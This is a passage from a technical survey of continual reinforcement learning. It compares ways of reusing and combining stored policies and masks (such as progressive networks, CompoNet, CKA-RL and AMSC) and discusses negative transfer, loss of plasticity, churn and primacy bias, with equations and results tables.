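In Nath and colleagues' system, agents send each other the full scores, which take as much space as the backbone's weights. Binary masks would be 32 times smaller, and the receiver could use a mask to act immediately, but it would have to create new scores before it could continue training. The agents must agree on which task is which, so the system depends on something outside it to identify the tasks.

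## Reusing and combining earlier policies

An agent that learns an independent mask for each CT-graph task has to relearn when to wait and when to branch every time. By the third task, two stored masks already encode this rule, but neither solves the new task because each leads to the wrong leaf. To benefit from these masks, the agent has to find out early in the new task's training block which parts of them help.

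### Following an old policy part of the way

Fernando Fernández and Manuela Veloso introduced policy reuse in 2006. Their agent learns a new task with Q-learning but sometimes lets an old policy choose its actions. At step $h$ of an episode, counting from 0, it follows the old policy with probability

$$\psi_h = \upsilon^h,$$

and otherwise follows the new policy, with occasional random actions. If $\upsilon = 0.95$, the old policy always chooses the first action, and its share falls to about half by the 14th. Q-learning is off-policy, so the new policy can learn from all of these steps.

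In the eight-leaf CT-graph, each leaf is seven steps away. Suppose the reward has moved to the neighbouring leaf, so only the last fork differs from the old task, and the new policy still acts at random. If correct actions always work the first time and the old policy waits correctly after the last fork, the agent finds the reward in about 1 episode in 22. An agent acting entirely at random would find it in 1 episode in 2,187. But if the reward has moved to the other half of the tree, the old policy takes the wrong branch at the first fork, and the agent takes the correct one only about 1 time in 60.

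The agent therefore has to choose which policy to reuse. It keeps a running average $W_i$ of the return from episodes in which it reused policy $i$, and picks policy $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\tau W_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau W_j}},$$

where $\tau$ grows during training. Using only the new policy is one of the options, so a harmful old policy gradually drops out. At the end of the task, the agent adds the new policy to its library only if reusing the best stored one earned clearly less. Bossens and Sobey's fixed library also chooses policies by the reward they earn, though its aim is to assign policies to tasks that return.

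In a CT-graph, every $W_i$ stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the reward. Before that, the agent has no basis for preferring one policy over another, so reuse can help only by chance.

### Progressive networks

Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed progressive networks in 2016. The agent trains a new network, called a column, for each task and freezes it when the task ends. Each layer of a new column receives input from the layer below it in every earlier column as well as its own:

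$$h_l^{(k)} = f\Big(W_l^{(k)} h_{l-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_l^{(k:j)} h_{l-1}^{(j)}\Big).$$

Here $h_l^{(k)}$ is the activity in layer $l$ of column $k$, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $W$ holds the column's own weights, and $U$ holds the weights on connections from old columns. Training adjusts only the new column's $W$ and $U$. If an old column computes something useful, the new column can build on it, and if not, training can push the connecting weights towards zero.

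Old columns never change, so the agent forgets nothing. But every new column needs connections from all the old ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks give 45 pairs of columns and 20 tasks give 190.

### Adding up old masks

Masks offer a cheaper way to combine skills, because every mask applies to the same frozen backbone. The agent switches each weight on or off according to a learned score, and it can add up the scores from different tasks before making that decision. In each layer, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues compute the scores for a new task that follows $k$ earlier ones as

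$$S = \beta_0 N + \beta_1 O_1 + \dots + \beta_k O_k,$$

where $N$ are new, randomly initialised scores and $O_i$ are the frozen scores from task $i$. The weights $\beta$ are positive and add up to 1 in each layer. Training on the new task adjusts the new scores and the $\beta$s. At the end of the block, the agent stores the sum as the new task's own scores, so it no longer needs the old masks to perform this task.

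The mask weights, $\beta$, were set in two ways at the start of a task. The first gives every mask the same weight, so after three tasks the new mask and the three old ones each get 0.25. The second, balanced version gives the new mask 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the old ones. Equal weights make the old masks harder to overrule as tasks accumulate. If three old tasks gave a connection an average score of 0.3, the new score has to fall below −0.9 to switch it off under equal weights, but only below −0.3 under balanced weights. With ten old tasks and the same average, the threshold is −3 under equal weights and still −0.3 under balanced weights.

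The table shows average forward transfer.

| Stream | Equal weights | Balanced weights | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT8 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 12 CT-graph tasks | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 10 grid-navigation tasks | −0.25 | 0.27 | −0.40 |
| 8 CT-graph tasks with two to five forks | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| CW10 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −4.06 |

Balanced weights did better in three of the streams, and equal weights did better in the stream whose later tasks were too hard to learn from scratch. In that stream, only the combination with equal weights learned all eight tasks. With balanced weights, the agent only partly learned the fifth and sixth, which have four forks. A likely reason is that balanced weights leave more randomness in the agent's starting behaviour, which makes it less likely to complete a long path. With five forks the path has 11 steps. An agent that takes the right action 90%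 of the time completes it in 31% of episodes, while one that is right 70% of the time completes it in 2%.

The combinations were no better than independent masks on Continual World. Over the whole stream, equal weights scored 272, balanced weights 237 and independent masks 247, with intervals of more than 100 either way. Combining masks also did not clearly help on the ProcGen video games, which look very different from one another.

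Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also found that the final values of the $\beta$s stayed close to equal in the CT-graph and grid-navigation streams, so training had hardly needed to adjust them. On CW10, the $\beta$s varied a lot between masks and between layers, which suggests that only some parts of some old policies were worth reusing.

### Attending to what old policies would do

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) introduces CompoNet, which grows more slowly than a progressive network. Both networks add a module for each task and freeze it afterwards, but a new module in CompoNet receives only the old modules' final outputs, while one in a progressive network receives the activity of whole layers. For a game with six actions, each old module in CompoNet passes on six numbers.

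At each step, all the old modules process the current state and propose an action distribution. The new module then does three things:

1. It uses attention, a mechanism that computes a weight for each item in a list, to average the old proposals. The weights depend on the current state, so the module can follow one old policy in some situations and another elsewhere.
2. A second attention step gathers information from the old proposals and from this average.
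3. A small network takes that information and the state, and computes a correction that the module adds to the average.

Suppose one old policy gives two actions the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the attention weights on the two policies are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is 0.725 and 0.275. If the second action is right in the new task, the small network can learn to output corrections of −0.5 and +0.5, which change the probabilities to 0.225 and 0.775. If an old policy already solves the task, the corrections can stay at zero.

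Malagón and colleagues tested the extreme cases on a version of the Atari game Space Invaders. When one old module had already learned the task and four others acted at random, attention quickly concentrated on the trained module and the agent learned much faster than from scratch. When all the old modules acted at random, attention stayed uniform, the agent relied on the correction, and it learned about as fast as from scratch. Random modules do not systematically prefer wrong actions, though, so these experiments do not test what happens when old policies are confidently wrong.

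They also compared methods on three streams, with a million steps per task and ten runs each. The streams were the CW20 sequence of robot tasks, ten versions of the Atari game Space Invaders, and seven versions of Freeway, also an Atari game. Each table cell gives average final success, then forward transfer.

| Method | Robot tasks | Space Invaders | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with a saved copy per task | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.99 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.64 |
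| Progressive networks | 0.41 / −0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| PackNet | 0.24 / −0.67 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
| CompoNet | 0.42 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.80 |

CompoNet was clearly better than progressive networks on the Atari games. But fine-tuning with a saved copy of the network for each task matched CompoNet on Space Invaders, and its storage also grows linearly with the number of tasks. When all tasks are versions of one game, the latest policy is a good starting point. On the robot tasks, no method gained anything from earlier tasks. Even fine-tuning from the most helpful single earlier task gave a forward transfer of −0.06, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues measured 0.46 with an older version of the same tasks.

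The number of weights in CompoNet grows linearly with the number of tasks, because each module's attention layers have the same size however many old modules there are. Computing an action takes longer as tasks are added, since every old module has to run. In theory this time grows quadratically, but in measurements with up to 300 tasks it grew more slowly.

### Adding up changes to the weights

In Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, the method, CKA-RL, combines old policies through the network's weights. The weights after the first task become a fixed base $\theta_{\text{base}}$. For each later task $k$, the agent learns a vector of weight changes $v_k$, which it adds to a weighted average of the old ones:

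$$\theta_k = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\alpha_j v_j + v_k, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \alpha_j = 1.$$

Training adjusts the $\alpha$s and $v_k$, which starts at zero. The first vector $v_1$ is always zero, so the agent can ignore the other old vectors by putting all the weight on $v_1$.

When the pool exceeds its limit (five vectors for the Atari games, eight for the robot tasks), the agent replaces the two vectors that point in the most similar directions with their average. This merging stops the pool from growing. The time to compute an action also stops growing, because the agent combines the vectors into one set of weights and runs only one network.

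On the same three streams, CKA-RL reached an average success of 0.75 and forward transfer of 0.50, compared with 0.72 and 0.47 for CompoNet. This is a small advantage given how much the runs varied. On Freeway, CompoNet scored 0.76 when Hu and colleagues ran it and 0.94 when its designers did, a larger gap than the one between the two methods. In an ablation on Freeway, a simple average of the old vectors ended slightly below plain fine-tuning with saved copies (0.74 against 0.75). Learned weights raised the score to 0.78, and merging to 0.79.

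Merging vectors keeps the agent's size constant, but once an old task's vector has been merged with another, the agent cannot rebuild that task's policy unless it has saved a separate copy. Hu and colleagues also tested the final policy alone on every task, and its average success was 0.40, about half the headline figure. On Freeway they report forgetting of 0.45 for CKA-RL and 0.49 for CompoNet, which never changes its old modules. These figures seem to measure how badly the latest policy does on old tasks, so they cannot be compared with the zero forgetting of an agent that loads the right mask.

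### Choosing masks by similarity

In all these methods except policy reuse, the agent learns how to combine old skills by training on the new task's reward. In October 2026, Nath and colleagues proposed Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition, or AMSC, in which the agent works this out from how similar the tasks are. The agent knows when a new task begins, but nobody tells it which old tasks resemble the new one. It then proceeds as follows:

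1. It creates random scores for the new task and starts acting with them, without any old masks.
2. Once it has enough experience, it samples recent steps and computes a fingerprint of the task from their states, actions and rewards.
3. It compares this fingerprint with the stored fingerprint of every old task.
4. It selects the relatively similar tasks and gives each a weight.
5. It adds their scores to the new task's scores, and turns the sum into a binary mask.
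6. It acts with this mask and trains only the new scores, repeating steps 2 to 5 at regular intervals.
7. At the end of the block, it freezes and stores the combined scores and the fingerprint.

The fingerprint compares the sampled steps with $R = 50$ fixed reference points. If point $r$ is $x_r$, and $y_r$ is the average of the steps matched to it, the fingerprint is the list of displacements,

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}\,(y_1 - x_1,\ \dots,\ y_R - x_R),$$

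and the agent blends each new fingerprint equally with its previous estimate. The similarity of two tasks is the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints.

To select masks, the agent first converts the similarities to z-scores, meaning that it subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a function called sparsemax to the z-scores $z_i$:

$$w_i = \max(z_i - t,\ 0),$$

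with the threshold $t$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the similarities to four old tasks are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The z-scores are 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15, the threshold is 0.49, and the weights are 0.66, 0.34, 0 and 0. The two dissimilar masks therefore have no influence at all, whereas the weights in Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues' method can become small but never reach zero.

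If the agent selects $m$ old masks, the combined scores in each layer are

$$C = \frac{1}{m+1}\,\hat S_{\text{new}} + \frac{m}{m+1}\sum_i w_i\, \hat S_i.$$

In the example, the new mask gets a weight of 0.33 and the old ones get 0.44 and 0.22. The hats mean the agent first scales each set of scores to the same overall size. Otherwise, an old task with large scores could dominate the sum even with a small weight.

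### The comparison on 28 and 16 tasks

Nath and colleagues built two streams in which later tasks extend earlier ones. CT28 has four families of CT-graphs, each with its own images. Within a family, the number of forks rises from two to eight, and the route to a leaf always begins with the previous, shorter route. Each task lasts 51,200 steps. MG16 has four families of grid worlds, each with its own symbols for walls, floors and doors. The worlds are chains of two to five rooms, and each task lasts 512,000 steps.

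All methods ran with the same seven random seeds. AUC covers only each task's own block, so later forgetting does not lower it.

| Method | CT28: AUC | Forward transfer | Forgetting | MG16: AUC | Forward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Replay, surprising steps | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
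| Replay, uniform sample | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Mask combination, equal weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Mask combination, balanced | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0 |
| CKA-RL | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.21 | 0.40 |
| CompoNet | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.85 | 0 |
| AMSC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent that learned from scratch forgot nothing but did badly because it could not learn most of the tasks in the time available. With eight forks, an agent acting at random would find the reward about once in 129 million episodes. AMSC learned most of these tasks almost immediately by starting from the masks for shorter routes.

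Replay did surprisingly well on CT28, although its long-term memory held only 20,000 of the 1.4 million steps. The version that stores the most surprising steps learned about as fast as AMSC, but by the end of the stream it had lost more than half of its performance on the average task, so its skills had lasted long enough to help with the next task in the family but not much longer. The version that stores a uniform sample kept most of its skills, and its AUC was not significantly below AMSC's.

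The MG16 result is less reliable. Nath and colleagues tried five sample sizes for computing the fingerprint, and 0.73 is the best result, obtained with 1,024 steps. The other four sizes gave between 0.54 and 0.63, no better than uniform replay.

Both streams also suit this kind of reuse, since nearly every task has a shorter version earlier in the stream. AMSC did less well on the ten robot tasks of CW10, which lack this structure. Its AUC was 0.48, compared with 0.41 for learning from scratch and 0.53 for balanced mask combination with learned weights. Its forward transfer was −1.21, compared with 0.12 for balanced combination, whose interval includes zero. The forward transfer formula exaggerates AMSC's deficit, because an agent learning from scratch is almost perfect on some of these tasks. On pressing a handle, for example, AMSC averaged 0.95 but its forward transfer was −4.67.

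AMSC applies the same proportions in every layer, whereas the balanced combination learned to rely mostly on the new mask in the middle layers (a weight of about 0.87) and almost entirely on old masks in the layer that outputs the average action (0.01 for the new mask). AMSC also gave old masks too much weight later in the stream. On the last task, unplugging a peg, old masks had 0.78 of the total weight in AMSC, which averaged 0.62 success, and 0.46 in the balanced combination, which averaged 0.92. Similarity seems able to identify related tasks without showing which layers to reuse.

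### Weights that settle too late

An agent that learns the weights from reward has almost no information about which old masks are useful until it gets its first reward. The weights would help most at the start of a block, but if the block is short or reward is rare, they may become accurate only when the agent no longer needs them.

On CT28, equal-weight combination got an AUC of 0 on all nine tasks that had six or more forks and came from outside the first family of graphs. By the time the agent reached these tasks, its library held at least 17 masks, most of them from other families, so the new mask started with a weight of less than 0.06.

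Nath and colleagues also compared AMSC, over the first fifth of each block, with MOSAIC, an earlier method that selects masks above a fixed level of similarity and learns their weights from reward. In this period AMSC averaged 0.86 and MOSAIC 0.35. AMSC got its first reward after about 2,300 steps and MOSAIC after 5,800. AMSC's first selection included the most helpful available mask 98% of the time, compared with 47% for a random selection of the same size. When the agent updated its selection every 5,120 steps instead of every 512, its AUC on CT28 fell from 0.94 to 0.83.

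However, learning the weights is not always too slow. When AMSC selected masks by similarity but learned their weights from reward, its AUC on CT28 was 0.92, hardly worse than with weights from similarity. When it used the same number of randomly chosen masks with the same weights, its AUC fell to 0.35. Most of the benefit therefore comes from quickly narrowing a large library down to a few relevant masks. The same selection also worked for adapters, which store skills as compact changes to the network's weights. Adapters combined by similarity scored 0.89, compared with 0.20 for separate adapters for each task.

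### A bad start can steer exploration

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data, so a bad starting policy can waste training time and keep the agent away from the new task's reward. This can happen when the agent wrongly treats a new task as familiar.

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues examined this by walking agents along the correct path of a new CT-graph task and recording the probability they gave to each action. After three tasks, the agent with equal weights already waited correctly at every wait state, but it strongly preferred the wrong branch at the second and third forks because old tasks had rewards at other leaves. The balanced version had milder preferences and was more likely to try other actions.

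The harm can be large even if most of the reused skill is correct. An agent that waits correctly and chooses branches at random finds the reward in 1 episode out of 8. If its old masks make it choose correctly 99% of the time at two forks but wrongly 99% of the time at the third, it finds the reward in only about 1 episode out of 100. This is still far better than starting from scratch with random actions, which finds it in 1 out of 2,187. But a strong wrong preference at two forks would reduce the agent's chance to about 1 in 10,000, which is worse than random actions.

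AMSC reduces the danger by ignoring dissimilar tasks, but it cannot detect when none of the old tasks is relevant. Z-scores measure similarity relative to the rest of the library, so if all four similarities in the example above were ten times smaller, the agent would still reuse the same two masks with the same weights. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when to avoid reuse to future work.

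Similarity also only partly predicts which old policies will help. Nath and colleagues measured how much each old policy helped with each new task when reused alone, and compared this with how similar the two tasks' fingerprints were. The correlation was 0.67 for CT28 tasks with four to eight forks and 0.48 for MG16. On CT28, the masks that AMSC regularly selected raised the AUC by an average of 0.66 when used alone, while the others raised it by 0.02. On MG16, AMSC regularly selected only 19 of the 47 masks that would have helped. Yet choosing masks by their measured benefit did worse than AMSC on CT28 (0.82) and no better on MG16 (0.66), so how well masks work alone does not determine how well they work together.

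### The best policy for one task may not be the best start for the next

All the methods so far store one solution per task, usually the final one. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, argue that this discards policies that would have been better starting points for later tasks. In their method, TeLAPA, the agent trains a policy with PPO and then makes many randomly altered copies. It tests these on the same task and archives about 256 that perform well and behave differently from one another. When the next task arrives, the agent picks a few varied policies from all its archives and trains each briefly on the new task. Among those that perform nearly best, it continues with the one that improved most.

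To see whether this variety matters, they took the stored policies that were good enough at one task and compared their performance on a second task after brief practice. In 35.5% of task pairs, another policy beat the one that had been best at the first task. The real advantage of the alternatives may be smaller, because the comparison picks the highest score from many candidates, and one will sometimes win by luck when tests are noisy.

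They also tested the agent on whole streams of five grid-world tasks, in which it faced each task repeatedly. The target success rate for each task was 90% of the best rate that agents typically achieved when learning it from scratch.

| Agent | Average success | Tasks that reached the target in first training | Steps to reach the target when a task returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch each time | 0.37 | 33% | 7.8 million |
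| One saved policy per task, reused when the task returns | 0.53 | 30% | 5.5 million |
| Fine-tuning | 0.59 | 37% | 6.6 million |
| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 50% | 3.4 million |

The intervals for the number of steps to reach the target are wide, about 2 million either way, so the ranking on that measure is uncertain. The agent that saved one policy per task forgot essentially nothing, whereas TeLAPA lost about 63% of its performance on tasks it had learned. TeLAPA still had a higher success rate because it learned more tasks and recovered them faster. Fine-tuning also did better than saving one policy per task, despite forgetting a lot, so carrying skills over to new tasks mattered more here than keeping them intact.

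Lillo and Cheney report that TeLAPA took 1.3 times as long to run as fine-tuning and used up to 53 GB of memory. Testing hundreds of altered policies also requires experience of the current task. In a short block, this would use up steps the agent needs to learn the task.

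## How earlier learning can slow later learning

Reusing the wrong stored policy gives an agent a bad start on a new task, but continuing to train the same network can do so too. One possible cause in the second case is loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves the network less able to learn any new task. Another is negative transfer, in which one earlier task hampers a particular later task but may leave others unaffected.

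Unlike forgetting, negative transfer and loss of plasticity show up on the new task, where the experienced network does worse than a fresh one. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the earlier tasks. The problem is negative transfer if it disappears when a different task comes first, and loss of plasticity if it appears whatever came before and grows with the length of the stream.

### Networks that stop learning

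Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on thousands of equally hard tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses, from 250 passes through 1,200 training images. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, accuracy at every learning rate tested had dropped to about that of a linear network (one with no nonlinear units) or lower.

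A second test started with five classes of images and added five at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline. With up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a new network trained on the same images. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate.

Dohare and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to run forwards on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also collapsed when the friction never changed. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million the robot was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues blame both forgetting, since the agent lost a good policy, and loss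 of plasticity, since it could not learn one again.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent's data and value estimates keep shifting as it learns, even within a single task.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating cycle of five Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames per visit, totalling a billion frames. It learned more slowly on later visits and usually finished with a worse policy, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Agents that cycled through ten games, or stayed for 50 million frames per visit, declined similarly, while the decline was milder with visits of 10 million frames. The experiments took over a month to run, so Abbas and colleagues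 averaged only five runs and call the results demonstrative. Their comparison agent, which resets before every visit, is idealised because they repeated Rainbow's first-visit results instead of training it.

The decline depended partly on how different the tasks were. When the agent switched between modes of a single game, its performance clearly deteriorated in Breakout. In Freeway, it recovered faster on later visits and surpassed its earlier performance, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in all but one mode.

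How much this matters for an agent with short blocks is uncertain. Dohare and colleagues found a decline on shuffled handwritten digits whether the task changed every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images. But they also say the damage accumulates over tasks and may not appear in a short stream. CT8 lasts only about 819,000 steps, so an agent may finish it before losing much plasticity.

### What changes inside the network

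A learner on its thousandth task differs from the same learner on its first only in its weights, so Dohare and colleagues looked for useful properties that random starting weights have and that training destroys.

**Inactive units.** The most common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a network consists of one such unit with weight 0.2, and task A requires output 0 on input 2. The output is 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.3 one training step changes the weight by $-0.3 \times 0.4 \times 2 = -0.24$, to −0.04, which gives the required output of 0. Task B then requires output 1 on the same input. Because $z$ is now negative, a small change in the weight doesn't change the output, so training leaves the weight at −0.04. The same happens with any positive input, so the unit is dead for all of them.

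Eventually, fewer than 1% of the units in Rainbow's value-estimating layers were active. On the agent's tenth visit to the game Alien, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although the loss remained large. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights still changed 75% as much as at first.

A linear unit in the example above would recover, because it has no threshold. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that even deep networks do not lose plasticity if all their layers are linear. But a linear network can learn only linear functions, so removing the nonlinearity altogether is not a practical solution.

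In many of the experiments by Dohare and colleagues, weights grew steadily during training. Large weights tend to make the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the learning rate must stay below 0.02 to avoid diverging in the first direction, so each step removes less than 2% of the error in the second.

**Less diverse features.** Units can also become so similar that they provide little separate information. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank of a layer,

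$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along its $k$-th independent direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Such a layer may be adequate for the current task but a poor starting point for the next one.

Training on one batch of data also changes the outputs for inputs outside that batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) studies these uncontrolled changes, which it calls churn. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) links churn to loss of plasticity through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries measure how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another.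 In the two-weight model, each entry is the overlap between two inputs.

Suppose two inputs to a linear output layer produce the features (1, 1) and (2, 2). The matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1. Any update that raises the first output by 1 raises the second by 2, so training the output layer cannot make the first output 1 and the second 0. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the rank of this matrix gradually falls as agents lose plasticity, and that churn gets worse as a result.

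It is still unclear which of these changes are causes and which are symptoms. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without noticeably worsening dead units, weight size or effective rank. All six types of unit they tested on a small problem also lost plasticity, so the dead zone of the ReLU cannot be the whole explanation.

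### When the trouble depends on the previous task

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained SAC and PPO on three Meta-World robot tasks in a row: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall and closing a window. Each task lasted 3 million steps, enough for a fresh agent to learn either of the last two well. After the sweeping task, both algorithms completely failed to learn to push around the wall, even though their weights were free to change. They then did much better at closing the window. This suggests that the network had not lost its general ability to learn, since that should have made the third task fail too.

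The usual signs of plasticity loss conflicted during the second task. The network had many inactive units and a low feature rank, but its weights were still changing a lot and its loss surface had not flattened. Four remedies for plasticity loss left success on the pushing task far below that of a fresh agent. The remedies included ReDo but not continual backpropagation, which also reinitialises inactive units.

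To find out how common the problem is, Ahn and colleagues selected 24 Meta-World tasks that a fresh agent can learn almost perfectly in 3 million steps. They sorted the tasks into eight groups by name and ran 780 two-task experiments, testing 39 pairings of groups with ten random seeds for each of two algorithms, PPO and SAC. Negative transfer was widespread, and generally worse for PPO. With SAC, tasks that involved sliding plates rarely caused negative transfer or were affected by it. Pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were often hard to learn after others, while sweeping tasks both caused negative transfer and were affected by it. The groups are crude, since two tasks with similar names can be quite different.

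Given these results, it is risky to assume that starting from an old skill does no harm. The tasks share a robot arm and a workspace, so a designer could easily have expected practice on one to help with the others.

### Replacing units one at a time

Continual backpropagation, the main remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, works like ordinary training except that it occasionally replaces a little-used unit. For each unit, it keeps a running score of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

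$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|.$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. Each training step then consists of the following:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. Update the score and age of every unit.
3. In each layer, multiply the number of units older than a minimum age by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a counter.
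4. When the counter exceeds 1, select the old enough unit with the lowest score and subtract 1 from the counter.
5. Give this unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, score and age to 0.

Because the new unit's outgoing weights are zero, adding it does not disturb what the network already computes. The minimum age gives the unit time to become useful before it can be replaced again. In a layer of 512 units, a replacement rate of 0.00001 means that about one unit is replaced every 200 updates.

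Continual backpropagation kept accuracy high over 5,000 ImageNet tasks and eliminated the decline on the 100-class problem. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a fresh network. It had therefore kept its ability to learn and used what it already knew to learn faster. In the ant experiments, the agent also needed a little weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, and its performance was sensitive to the rate at which units were replaced. Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting, because it scores units only by their usefulness for current data.

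Dohare and colleagues conclude that deep networks need a source of randomness besides gradient descent to keep learning. Results with other methods cast some doubt on this. Abbas and colleagues replaced Rainbow's ReLUs with concatenated ReLUs, which output both $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$, so one of the two is active unless $z$ is exactly 0. This change adds no randomness, but the agent maintained or improved its performance over ten visits to each game. It still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it.

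Plasticity loss is harder to remedy in on-policy agents, according to Juliani and Ash (2024) in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several remedies that had worked in other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy. "Regenerative" methods helped consistently, both in grid worlds and in harder settings such as Montezuma's Revenge.

### Reducing churn

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced a method called C-CHAIN, which tries to limit the side effects of each update:

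1. Draw an ordinary training batch and a separate reference batch.
2. Compute the usual reinforcement-learning loss on the training batch.
3. Measure how far the outputs on the reference batch have moved from those of a slightly older copy of the network.
4. Update the weights to reduce the usual loss plus a penalty on that movement.

C-CHAIN's loss resembles CLEAR's cloning losses, but it compares the network with a recent copy of itself, so it limits side effects without trying to preserve old skills. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that reducing churn helps keep the rank of the kernel matrix from collapsing and adapts the size of the training steps. C-CHAIN beat the methods they compared it with on four sets of environments, including simulated robots and the ProcGen video games.

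Other researchers have since tried to solve the problem by changing the network's design. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) introduces layers that combine a fixed path with a learnable one, in proportions that depend on the input. Plasticity loss also affects larger modular networks. *SPHERE* (2026) addresses it in mixture-of-experts policies, which divide a network into specialised parts.

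### More updates per step

An agent with little time on each task can try to learn more from each step of experience by raising its replay ratio, the number of weight updates per step of interaction. This takes more computation but no additional experience, so it is an obvious way to improve sample efficiency. But the agent may overfit its first experiences and then be unable to learn properly from later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

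"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports an extreme case of overtraining on early experience, using soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simulated four-legged robot. After collecting 100 steps of experience, the agent made 100,000 updates on them and then continued with normal training. Almost a million steps later, it still had not recovered.

In a second experiment, an agent made nine updates per step and performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy of the same agent, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had collected good enough data but had lost the ability to learn from them.

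Uniform replay makes the bias worse, because old experience has had more chances to be drawn. If an agent draws a batch of 256 experiences per step from everything it has stored, the expected number of times it uses an experience from step $t$ by step $T$ is about

$$256\,\ln\frac{T}{t}.$$

By step 1,000,000, an experience from step 1,000 has been sampled about 1,770 times on average, and one from step 500,000 about 180 times. With 32 updates per step, both numbers are 32 times larger.

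### Resetting the network but keeping the experience

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reinitialise part or all of the network at regular intervals but keep the replay buffer, so the agent can relearn quickly from stored data. They applied it to three algorithms. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. A score of 1 is human level for Atari, and 1,000 is roughly the maximum for the robot tasks.

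| Algorithm and tasks | What it resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 layers, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | all layers, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | last 3 of 7 layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

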